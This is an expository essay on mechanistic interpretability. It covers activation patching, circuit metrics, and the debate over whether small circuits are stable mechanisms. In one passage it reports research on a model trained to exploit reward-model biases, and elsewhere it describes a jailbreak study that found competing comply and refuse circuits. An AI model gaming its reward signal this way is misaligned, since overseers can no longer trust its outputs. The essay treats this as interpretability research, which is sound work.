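This account makes predictions about the weights as well as the behaviour. If M matches similar tokens and W copies them, then both matrices, as maps from tokens to tokens, should have mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that they map each token towards itself. Elhage and colleagues found this for all the induction heads in a two-layer model.

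In larger models, researchers usually settle for defining mechanisms by their behaviour. Olsson and colleagues count a head as an induction head if, on repeated random text, it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's probability. Yin and Steinhardt score heads by the average share of attention that goes to that token. These definitions are practical, but two heads with the same score could work by different mechanisms. Elhage and colleagues mention a second algorithm, available to models that keep position information in the residual stream, that would also produce induction heads.

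### Finding a circuit

The basic experiment is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of finding where a model recalls which city the Colosseum is in. A researcher picks a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and a corrupted one, "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved value. If the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest.

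Patching clean activations into the corrupted run shows which parts are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching in the other direction shows which are necessary to maintain it. Either way, patching detects only what differs between the prompts. Both landmark prompts are English sentences about a location, so parts that handle English or recognise a question about place will not show up.

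Ablation is cruder. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, an arbitrary value, when later parts of the model may depend on the output's usual average. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it, so they switched to mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over other inputs. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about which name had already appeared.

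Researchers can trace the output back to the heads that affect it directly, then to the heads that affect those. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates this by testing the edges into the output, keeping the important ones, and repeating the test on the components they come from.

Patching every part separately takes a separate run for each, which is expensive for a few hundred components and hopeless for 300,000 neurons. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates all the effects at once:

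estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × slope

The slope is the gradient of the model's score with respect to the activation, and a single backward pass computes it for every part. The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line, so it can be badly wrong. Suppose the score equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. If the clean activation is 3 and the corrupted one is 0, real patching lowers the score by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

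A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. In this example, using five points (activations of 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4) gives an average slope of 0.4 and an estimate of −1.2, which is much closer to the true value. These methods are still approximations, and Li and Subramani found that two of them often returned quite different circuits for the same task.

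### Testing a circuit

The result of such a search is still a hypothesis. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Researchers have defined metrics for most of these criteria.

**Faithfulness** measures whether the circuit is enough by itself. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define it as

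faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where m is the model's average preference for the right answer over the corrupted prompt's answer. For m(circuit), the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit; for m(empty), the circuit as well. If the full model scores 4, the empty one −4 and the circuit 2, faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. It can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has heads like this, which lower the probability of the correct name.

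**Necessity** measures how much the model depends on the circuit. Removing almost anything from a network does some damage, so Li and Subramani compare the circuit with a random control, which has the same number of heads and MLP blocks but comes from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If accuracy is 100% in the intact model, 90% without the control and 30% without the circuit, necessity is 0.6. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* similarly compared removing induction heads with removing other heads.

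**Consistency** requires a separate circuit Cᵢ for each example i. Let S be the set of units that appear in at least half of these circuits. Then

consistency = average over i of (number of units in both S and Cᵢ) / (number of units in Cᵢ)

Suppose three examples give the circuits {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, e, f}. Then S is {a, b}, the shares of the three circuits that fall in S are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and consistency, their average, is about 0.56. Researchers can make the test stricter by requiring each unit in S to appear in, say, 90% of the circuits.

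**Specificity** compares a task's own circuit with those of other tasks:

specificity = accuracy lost on task A by ablating A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A by ablating each other task's circuit

If A loses 60 points in the first case and 58 in the second, the gap is only 2 points, so we learn little about A in particular from its circuit. In Li and Subramani's experiments, circuits of components tended to be consistent but not specific, while circuits of neurons tended to be specific but not consistent.

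A mechanism can pass all four tests on one set of prompts in one model. The dispute between the bottom-up and top-down views is about stability, so two further tests matter more.

**Transfer** concerns reworded versions of a task. Rai and colleagues changed active sentences to passive ones, two people to three, or names to single letters, and searched for a circuit on each version separately. For versions i and j,

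shortfall = faithfulness of j's circuit on j − faithfulness of i's circuit on j

They count a shortfall as a failure when it is larger than random variation between test prompts would explain. Both directions are worth testing, because a circuit for a harder version may contain everything an easier version needs, but not the other way round.

**Survival** across training has no agreed formula. One option is to adapt the transfer test, replacing the reworded task with a later stage of training:

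shortfall = faithfulness of the later model's own circuit − faithfulness of the earlier circuit in the later model

This would work for a single model whose heads keep their roles. If an algorithm moved to different heads during training, the formula would give a failing result even though the algorithm had survived. Separately trained models have no matching heads, so we have to compare their algorithms instead. Bereska and Gavves distinguish weak universality, the claim that models converge on similar solutions, from strong universality, the claim that they converge on the same features and circuits.

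In this dispute, a small circuit counts as a stable mechanism if it is faithful and necessary, and remains so when the examples, the wording and the stage of training change.

### Hard cases

Li and Subramani found 17 components of Llama-3.2-3B that belonged to the circuits of all six tasks they studied. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which sent 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the beginning of the text as to the rest of the prompt. Components like these can pass the tests of necessity and consistency on many tasks, but they fail the test of specificity. Removing one can stop the model from doing a task without showing how the model does it.

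Dismissing such shared parts as unstable would be a mistake, though. Li and Subramani suggest that models may generalise precisely by reusing general-purpose machinery. If so, the shared parts deserve study in their own right. Identifying what they do would support the bottom-up view as an explanation, but intervening on them would still be a poor way to change one behaviour without affecting others.

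Two redundant components cause a different problem. If either is enough to produce a behaviour, ablating one alone does nothing because the other takes over. Neither therefore counts as necessary, although ablating both destroys the behaviour. Wang and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 small, where backup heads start copying the name only after researchers ablate the heads that normally do it. Backups may compensate only in part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up about 70% of the loss, so removing the original heads still had a visible effect.

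Testing the pair together solves the problem. So does patching clean activations into a corrupted run, because restoring either component is enough to recover the behaviour. If a behaviour needs both components, restoring one at a time shows nothing, but ablating either one reveals its role. Redundancy also explains why faithfulness isn't enough. A circuit containing only A could be perfectly faithful but fail what Wang and colleagues call completeness, the further requirement that a circuit include every part the model uses for the task. Redundancy gives only mild support to the top-down complaint that studying parts one at a time reveals too little, since a pair of heads is still a small mechanism.

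The last case is a circuit that is faithful only on prompts like those used to find it. Suppose that in every prompt about Mary and John, the correct name came first. A circuit that copied the first name would look faithful, even on new prompts from the same template, but it would fail when a sentence began "When John and Mary", so it does not meet the transfer criterion. Rai and colleagues report a less extreme example from Qwen2.5-7B, in a task where the model had to recall which object was in each box. The circuit for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

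A circuit can also be faithful because it contains two mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems and box questions in equal numbers, the search returned one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, although a circuit for either task alone did badly on the other. More prompts from the same mixture would not reveal that there are two mechanisms. In principle, the consistency test with its threshold at half would also miss this, because a part used in every addition problem but no box question appears in exactly half of the circuits and so counts as common to all. Raising the threshold to 75% would leave only the parts used in both tasks, and the score would fall.

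## The argument for each side, premise by premise

A circuit that passed all these tests would still be one circuit in one model. Each side needs further premises to generalize from such findings to AI systems as a whole, and some of those premises are much weaker than others.

### The top-down argument

Hendrycks and Hiscott set out the top-down case in their essay for AI Frontiers in May 2025. Their argument has roughly four premises:

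1. AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another through countless weak, nonlinear connections.
2. Scientists understand complex systems through higher-level regularities and don't try to trace every part.
3. A model whose weights fill terabytes has no explanation short enough for a person to grasp.
4. Shortening the explanation loses the rare cases, which is often where the danger lies.

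They conclude that interpretability should start from high-level properties, as meteorology and psychology do.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support the claim about weak connections by pointing out that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers. They infer that the organisation of the parts matters far more than any part in isolation. But the missing layer may have done little for the behaviour in question, or other parts may have compensated, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Some behaviours also depend heavily on a few parts. For example, removing induction heads reduced two models' performance on artificial sequences to chance. Researchers therefore need to measure how diffuse the connections are for each behaviour, because they can't infer it from a model's size alone.

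Small mechanisms can also be useful in a clearly complex system. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning borrow from each other, gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by increasing dopamine but can also cause headaches. Someone who knew only that the headaches and the relief occur together might worry that treating the headaches would end the relief, while someone who knew the mechanism would expect the relief to continue.

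The comparison with weather is weaker than it looks. Meteorologists ignore individual molecules partly because they can't record every molecule, remove a few, and run the same afternoon again. Researchers can do the equivalent with a network. Meteorologists also have good equations for bulk quantities like pressure. The nearest thing for language models is the smooth curve that relates training resources to average error, which doesn't predict which requests a model will refuse.

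Still, access to the parts may help less than hoped. According to The Transmitter, neuroscientists' tools can fail to explain even modestly complex computing circuits, and fully understanding a network's circuits could, in the worst case, take a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Silencing every subset of 100 neurons would take about 10^30 experiments.

Some critics of interpretability argue from weak emergence instead, using water as an example. Even with a perfect simulation of the molecules, they argue, one would have to run the whole simulation to find out how water behaves in a new situation, and studying a few molecules wouldn't help. *The limited upside of interpretability* applies similar reasoning to a future AI agent acting in the world. If the agent and its environment are together computationally irreducible, the most efficient way to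 predict the agent is to run it in exactly that environment. Coarse-grained models might still make robust but limited predictions under new conditions.

Water is an awkward example because it has an effective theory, fluid dynamics, and the question is whether language models have one too. Irreducibility also rules out top-down shortcuts to the exact outcome as well as bottom-up ones.

### The argument from compression

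The premise about length rests on an argument about compression. A paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph explanation would be about a billion times shorter than the weights. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that if so short a description captured what the model does, developers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same job. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem ages ago.

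The argument that a short explanation would make the model redundant is convincing for an explanation of everything the model does, but few people need a complete explanation to fit in a paragraph. An explanation of one behaviour can be short without making the model redundant, because the model does many other things. Many of the weights may also store facts, which take up space without complicating the procedure that uses them.

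In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin", and the researchers found that features for Texas were active between the question and the answer. When they suppressed these features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The procedure can be described briefly as "find the state, then name its capital", although a list of every state and capital would be longer. The description is also incomplete, because a more direct path from Dallas to Austin was active at the same time.

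A long explanation can be useful too. Engineers work on an operating system without keeping all its source code in mind, by reading the part they need and using software to search the rest. People could use an explanation of a model in the same way if it divides into parts that make sense separately and if they can trust the software, though neither condition is guaranteed.

Hinton's remark shows that people couldn't write down the rules in advance. It leaves open whether researchers can find rules afterwards, stated in terms of features the network has learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that they can, because networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it is only an assumption that such understandable processes exist. The assumption has held for some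 behaviours, but that doesn't establish it for most.

Hendrycks and Hiscott reasonably worry that if we keep only a model's main features, we lose the long tail of inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer, but top-down summaries have the same problem. For example, "This model refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests" leaves out everything about the other 0.1%. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which finds and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons, and they propose to assess and engineer a model's compliance with safety objectives directly at that level. Any such assessment still uses a set of inputs in which rare cases will be rare.

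Mechanisms sometimes do better here, because researchers can use them to find failures that nobody has looked for. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default and are suppressed by features for familiar names. This suggests the model will tend to guess when asked about people it has heard of but knows little about. The researchers found some evidence that this mechanism caused one error, in which the model credited an author whose name it recognised with a paper by other people. Anyone who knew the mechanism could have searched for more errors of this kind.

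Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record, and describe the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent". Their examples differ in how much they count against circuits. One is saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter to a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. This is a serious problem for saliency maps, but they relate inputs to outputs and don't identify mechanisms. Another example is sparse autoencoders, which did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Google DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they would give work on them lower priority. The result weakens the case for sparse autoencoders as a safety tool, but a method can be a poor detector and still find real mechanisms.

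The most relevant example is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, researchers found a group of units that seemed responsible for one task, but the units did worse when the task's format changed slightly. If that were typical, it would be a serious problem for the bottom-up view.

### The bottom-up argument

The modern bottom-up argument comes from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, who were then studying an image classifier called InceptionV1 at OpenAI. They compared their work to the early use of microscopes and made three claims, which they called speculative:

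1. Networks consist of features, which correspond to directions in a layer's activations and which people can understand.
2. Weights connect these features into circuits, which people can also understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form across models and tasks (universality).

Some proponents of stable small mechanisms hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about a model's behaviour into statements about circuits. This amounts to a fourth premise, that researchers can predict what a model will do from what its circuits do. The claim that knowledge of parts carries over to new settings depends on this premise at least as much as on universality.

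Olah and colleagues' best evidence concerned curve detectors, neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. They worked out from the weights how these neurons function. Each one adds up the signals of earlier, cruder detectors whose angle fits the curve at that point, and subtracts the signals of those with the opposite angle. The researchers then set the weights by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm, and got detectors that behaved much like the originals. That is a demanding test of an explanation, though curve detectors are a small and early part of the network.

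Lindsey and colleagues made a similar case for language models five years later. They treat features as the likely basic units of computation and trace how features affect one another on a given prompt. Some of the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for sums are also active in very different contexts that require addition. If such reuse is common, what researchers learn from arithmetic prompts will help them elsewhere.

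Advocates disagree about how much they need universality. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls it a fundamental premise and says that without it the effort to understand language models would be practically doomed, since every network could solve the same task in its own way. Olah and colleagues thought that its failure wouldn't be completely fatal, but that researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Their view seems closer to the truth, because a circuit found in only one widely used model could still help people explain and control that model. But researchers could no longer apply what they learned from one model to the next, and they would lose the hope, mentioned in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), of transferring results from toy models to the largest ones.

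In 2020, Olah and colleagues admitted that the evidence for universality was anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and one other simple type of feature in four image networks. There is now much more evidence about language models, and it is mixed.

### Objections to the bottom-up premises

Lindsey and colleagues concede that the idea of a feature is still vague. They describe a feature that responds to law and government in Texas. Only its connection with Texas mattered on the Dallas prompt, but the legal side might matter more on another prompt, so a feature's role can change even when its meaning stays the same.

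The two sides are closer on this premise than they sound. Representation engineers look for patterns of activity across many neurons, and such a pattern can be a direction in the activations, which is a feature as *Zoom In* defines the term. The two sides disagree mainly about whether it is worth tracing how features produce one another.

A more serious objection is that recurring parts don't determine how they combine. Many computer chips use the same few logic gates, but we can learn very little about what a program will do from knowing the gates. When Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak, they found one circuit that promoted complying and another that promoted refusing. Even if both circuits occur in every chat model, we would still need to know which one will have the stronger effect to predict whether a new jailbreak will work.

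Another of their experiments shows the same problem in more detail, using a model that other researchers had trained to score well with reward models (the scoring systems used in reinforcement learning) by exploiting their supposed biases. One such bias was giving higher scores to poems that end with a rhyme about the poem itself. Features for these biases were active in every chat tested, and suppressing them cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. The same features contributed much less when the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, a habit that the training had targeted directly, unlike the extra rhyme. Most of the influence on that recommendation came from pathways that didn't involve these features at all.

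Defenders of the small-mechanism view can reply that interactions between circuits are mechanisms too, and that some are simple. When a model adds 47 and 25, for example, one circuit computes the last digit, 2, and another computes the rough size, about 70, which together give 72. Olah and colleagues suggested that motifs, patterns of connection that recur in many circuits, might eventually matter more than the individual circuits. These replies show that interactions between circuits are sometimes simple enough to analyse. But Lindsey and colleagues report that nearly every prompt they studied involved several pathways in parallel, so the simple cases may not be typical.

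Selection is another problem. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample. The other prompts may involve equally tidy mechanisms that current tools miss, or no tidy mechanism at all. A few successes show that small mechanisms exist, which is consistent with the top-down view. To show that such mechanisms are typical, researchers would have to choose prompts at random in advance and report every failure.

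### Whether anyone can find the circuits

Even if every behaviour had a small circuit, finding it might take too long. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that it is NP-hard to find a set of neurons, within a given size limit, that matches a multilayer perceptron's output on a given input. This means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

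Requiring the circuit to work on all inputs makes the problem even harder. The problem remains hard when the network is shallower or when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest. Transformers contain MLP blocks, so the results are also relevant to neuron-level circuits in language models.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, have a toy example that shows how a search can go wrong. A network takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. It has six parts:

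a = y, b = x, c = x, d = x ⊕ y, e = x ⊕ y, f = 0

The network combines all six parts with ⊕ (exclusive or), which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. Equal values cancel, so the output is y. A search that removes one part at a time can remove f, but it then stops with five parts, because removing any one of them changes the output. However, a alone would give the same output, and so would b and d together. The search therefore misses the smallest circuit, a, and two circuits with no part in common reproduce the behaviour equally well.

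These proofs concern the worst case, and people often solve NP-hard problems in practice when the instances they care about have helpful structure. Trained networks might have such structure, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They are more hopeful about easier questions. For example, a fast method can find a circuit that reproduces the output for a given input and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. The circuit may include many neurons that do nothing useful, but researchers can test it and use it to choose where to intervene.

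Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in small image networks, using a program that had to prove at each step that the circuit's output would stay close to the full network's for every small change to the given inputs. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of ordinary circuits, depending on the dataset, had this property. The certified circuits all had it, by design, and were on average only 2% to 26% larger. They took between 3 and 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for the ordinary ones. This is encouraging, but current verification tools can't handle the largest models, and a guarantee about tiny changes to an image doesn't cover a reworded prompt.

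Intractability at the lower level does not make the higher level easy. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, had already proved a similar result and discussed what it means for whether to study a mind's physical workings or its functions. But top-down researchers still have to find the right high-level variables, and they cannot try every way of grouping a large network's states. Like bottom-up researchers, they rely on heuristics and on knowing what to look for.

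### A different best level for each behaviour

A middle position is that different behaviours are best described at different levels. Kästner and Crook move towards this position in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They object that dividing a system up and studying the pieces fails to show how it works as a whole, but they still want to find mechanisms. They advise borrowing the coordinated strategies that life scientists use to uncover how a system is organised.

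The two camps have similar standards for choosing a level of description, as both favour whichever one keeps working when conditions change. The Transmitter describes a view, common in statistics and machine learning, that causal relations are those that still predict correctly after interventions have removed misleading correlations. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to work at the level with the most invariances.

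The middle position can explain any result after the fact. If a circuit predicts a behaviour, the circuit counts as the right level, and if it doesn't, some higher level does. The examples of copying, counting letters and the naming game fit the position but don't support it, because the level in each case was chosen after the result was known.

The view that each level governs some behaviours is substantial only if its supporters state in advance which level will predict which behaviour. For refusals, a researcher might first measure how much of a model's refusal behaviour a small circuit accounts for on familiar prompts. The rule could be to forecast from the circuit if it accounts for at least 80%, and otherwise from average refusal rates for each type of request. The threshold is arbitrary, but the researcher has to fix it before anyone tries a new set of jailbreaks. The researcher then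 forecasts the model's responses to those jailbreaks with both methods. If the method the rule rejected is consistently more accurate, the rule is wrong. The researcher can't run the model on the jailbreaks to make either forecast, since that would be observing the behaviour rather than predicting it.

### What evidence can decide

Experiments can test most of these premises. For its strongest claims, the bottom-up view needs the following to be true:

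- The same features and circuits serve different inputs and tasks.
- They survive further training, and similar ones form in other models.
- Someone who understands several circuits separately can predict what happens when all of them are active.
- Circuits from randomly chosen prompts are about as orderly as the published examples.
- Real networks are much easier to search than the worst cases.

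The top-down view needs a different set:

- Most behaviours depend on many weak contributions, so that removing a few well-chosen parts does little more harm than removing the same number at random.
- Some system-level variables predict behaviour in settings where nobody has yet measured it.
- Those variables also give some warning of rare failures.

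## Whether the same circuits serve different inputs and tasks

In 2022, Wang and colleagues published a circuit that explained how GPT-2 small completes one artificial kind of sentence. Critics could fairly question whether it helped explain the rest of the model's behaviour. If GPT-2 small used a different set of parts for every task, a complete collection of circuits would be about as hard to understand as the model itself.

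### One circuit, two tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave early evidence against this worry in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They first found that GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the same model, also has the names circuit, including the "inhibition heads" that steer attention away from the repeated name and the "mover heads" that copy the other one.

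In their second task, the model gets a list of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must give the colour of one of them. Both tasks require the model to choose between several words in the prompt and copy one, though this prompt looks nothing like a sentence about Mary and John. Merullo and colleagues took the 2% of heads that mattered most for each task. The two sets contained 32 heads between them, and 25 of these (78%) belonged to both. The main difference was in how the mover heads are directed to the right word. In the name task, inhibition heads steer them away from the wrong word, while in the colour task three other heads signal which object the question is about.

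GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active on this task as well, but they spread their attention over all the colours, which didn't help. The researchers forced these heads, and a head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and no answer that had been right became wrong. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit.

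Nobody could use this intervention to improve the model, because the researchers had to know the answers to set where the heads attend. But Merullo and colleagues used a circuit from one task to predict what an intervention would do in another, which is strong evidence that part of the circuit plays the same role in both. It is weaker evidence about how common such reuse is, because they chose the second task expecting it to need a similar process.

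### Parts that recur and parts that are specific

Two tasks can also share parts simply because every task needs those parts. Li and Subramani designed their study to detect this. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the names task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and science exam questions at two levels of difficulty. In five models of up to 4 billion parameters, they built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, using the 10% of units with the largest estimated effects. They then measured the damage from ablation on another 200 examples. They ran the whole procedure with two attribution methods, integrated gradients and relevance patching, which makes a similar calculation with a modified gradient.

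| Units | Attribution method | Median consistency | Average specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The high consistency of components arises partly because circuits draw heavily on a small set of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so a 10% circuit contains 24 of them. With integrated gradients, MLP blocks score so highly that they fill nearly all of these places, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks. Any two circuits built this way will therefore share most of their components, whatever the tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the typical circuit for addition contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, plus 42 heads. Repeatedly finding the same circuit in these models is mostly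 evidence that they need their MLP blocks.

Li and Subramani also ablated the parts of a circuit that it did not share with a second circuit. For most tasks, this did at least as much harm to other tasks as to the circuit's own task. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when they ablated the parts exclusive to its circuit, while the other tasks lost 25% on average.

These results make the 78% overlap weaker evidence for a shared algorithm, but they don't fully account for it. Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, so MLP blocks could not have inflated their figure. They also point out that GPT-2 small's circuit for judging whether one number is greater than another shares essentially no heads with the names circuit. Their best evidence was the intervention, which doesn't depend on how one counts the overlap.

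The disagreement between attribution methods is more worrying, because in Li and Subramani's tests the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of units in both divided by the number in either. Among a model's components, the circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while those that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. If each circuit had 100 parts, about 37 would be shared in the first case and 72 in the second.

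Both methods could still be right. Rai and colleagues cite work by Chen and others (2026) showing that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task, as in the toy network with two separate circuits for one output. If addition works this way, the phrase "the circuit for addition" is misleading, and ablating one of the circuits may not remove the behaviour.

### Rewording the task

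The transfer test, an alternative to comparing circuits part by part, measures whether a circuit still works when the task changes slightly. Rai and colleagues ran it on 32 variants of four tasks, in up to three models.

| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Names | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
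| Objects in boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs passed in both directions, but counting each direction separately, 172 of the 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. One-way transfer often has an explanation that doesn't count against stable circuits. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also handled sums of two, but a circuit for sums of two did not handle sums of three. The total also depends heavily on the boxes task, which supplies three quarters of the pairs.

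Every circuit transferred on the repeated sequences, which are the kind of input induction heads work on. So the best-understood small mechanism in language models also looks like the most stable in this test.

Transfer fails more gradually in the boxes task. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first object's circuit did badly on questions about the eighth, but transfer weakened steadily as the positions got further apart. Circuit overlap also fell steadily, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth. This looks more like several mechanisms whose contributions change with position than a switch between two unrelated circuits. Rai and colleagues cite a study by Gur-Arieh and others (2025) that supports this interpretation. It found three interacting mechanisms for such questions, where earlier research had found a single circuit.

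A researcher who pooled all the positions would probably not notice separate mechanisms, since a single faithful circuit can contain two. Rai and colleagues found such a circuit for a mixture of addition and box questions. It shared 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit, 28% with both, and 2% with neither, so the search had largely merged two circuits.

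Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples with similar attribution scores and looking for a circuit in each group. In all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, this mostly separated the two variants. In four of the seven, the groups' circuits clearly specialised in one variant or the other, compared with two of the seven when the groups were random. For the other pairs, grouping by attribution scores was not consistently better than random grouping. The method can therefore reveal large differences between mechanisms, but it often misses small ones.

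Taken to its limit, this approach gives every prompt its own circuit. Lindsey and colleagues built such circuits for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features as the units, and called them attribution graphs. They judged the method successful on about a quarter of prompts, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the graphs explain. Because each graph covers a single prompt, researchers have to compare graphs or test a mechanism on other prompts to learn whether it recurs.

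### Self-repair

All these studies rely mainly on ablation, which means switching off parts of a model. Later parts often compensate for the one switched off, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. This self-repair is a weakness of the method because the effect of removing one part depends on which others are working.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared two ways of identifying eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. The first ranked heads by how much removing each one harmed the intact model. It placed a backup head above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The second removed the three main name-copying heads and ranked the others by how much their effects had grown, which placed the backup head higher 94% of the time. Testing heads one at a time in the intact model would have missed most of the backups.

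Results like this seem to favour the top-down view, since a head's importance apparently depends on more than the head itself. But much depends on how self-repair works. A backup component might do nothing until the main one fails, or it might follow one fixed rule all along and respond differently because its input has changed.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that a head can appear to change roles while following a fixed rule. One example is a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of whatever the model is about to predict. If researchers remove the parts that produce the prediction, this head has less to suppress, so it appears to help, although it still follows the same rule.

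To test the idea more widely, they had four models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ablating these core neurons would have tested a single point, so the researchers varied the signal from them in steps. Let λ be 1 when the signal has its normal value, 0 when it says nothing about truth, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite verdict. For each later unit, they then fitted

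contribution to the verdict = own + γλ

where "own" and γ are constants for that unit. (They allowed "own" to differ between true and false statements.)

Suppose "own" is 1 and γ is −2. In the intact model, the unit's contribution is −1, so it works against the correct verdict. Neutralising the core signal changes the contribution to +1, and reversing the signal changes it to +3. The contribution is the same linear function of the core signal in all three cases, even though an ordinary ablation would show the unit switching from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it.

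Of the 81 units tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and in 52 of these it was negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted 65% to 91% of the variation in results at values in between, depending on the model. The size of γ also tended to be larger where the weights connected a unit more closely to the core. In this task, then, much of the apparent dependence on context comes from a simple relationship between two small parts, which fits the bottom-up view.

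Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so we don't know how typical those units are. Their law holds only within the normal range of the core signal. Rushing and Nanda had earlier concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410M, a small open model, the backup heads responded more strongly as the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not reproduce this response. At least some of the effect must therefore travel by other routes, so a rule about one pair of parts may not be enough to predict it.

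### Arithmetic by many rules of thumb

A behaviour can depend on small mechanisms without having a small circuit. For example, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that language models do arithmetic using a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to patterns in the numbers or the answer, such as a range of values or a certain remainder after division, and raise the probability of answers that fit.

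To compute 38 + 45, a model might use one neuron that promotes answers from 75 to 95, another that promotes answers from 60 to 90, and a third that promotes answers ending in 3. Only 83 fits all three, so the model promotes it most, although none of these neurons adds the two numbers. A real model would use many more neurons, and some would promote only wrong answers to a given sum.

If models work like this, neuron-level circuits will look inconsistent. The neuron for answers ending in 3 does not contribute to most other sums, so it will be missing from most of their circuits, even though its role never changes. This could explain part of the low consistency that Li and Subramani found, because their measure compares single examples and a stable neuron with a narrow role will score low on it.

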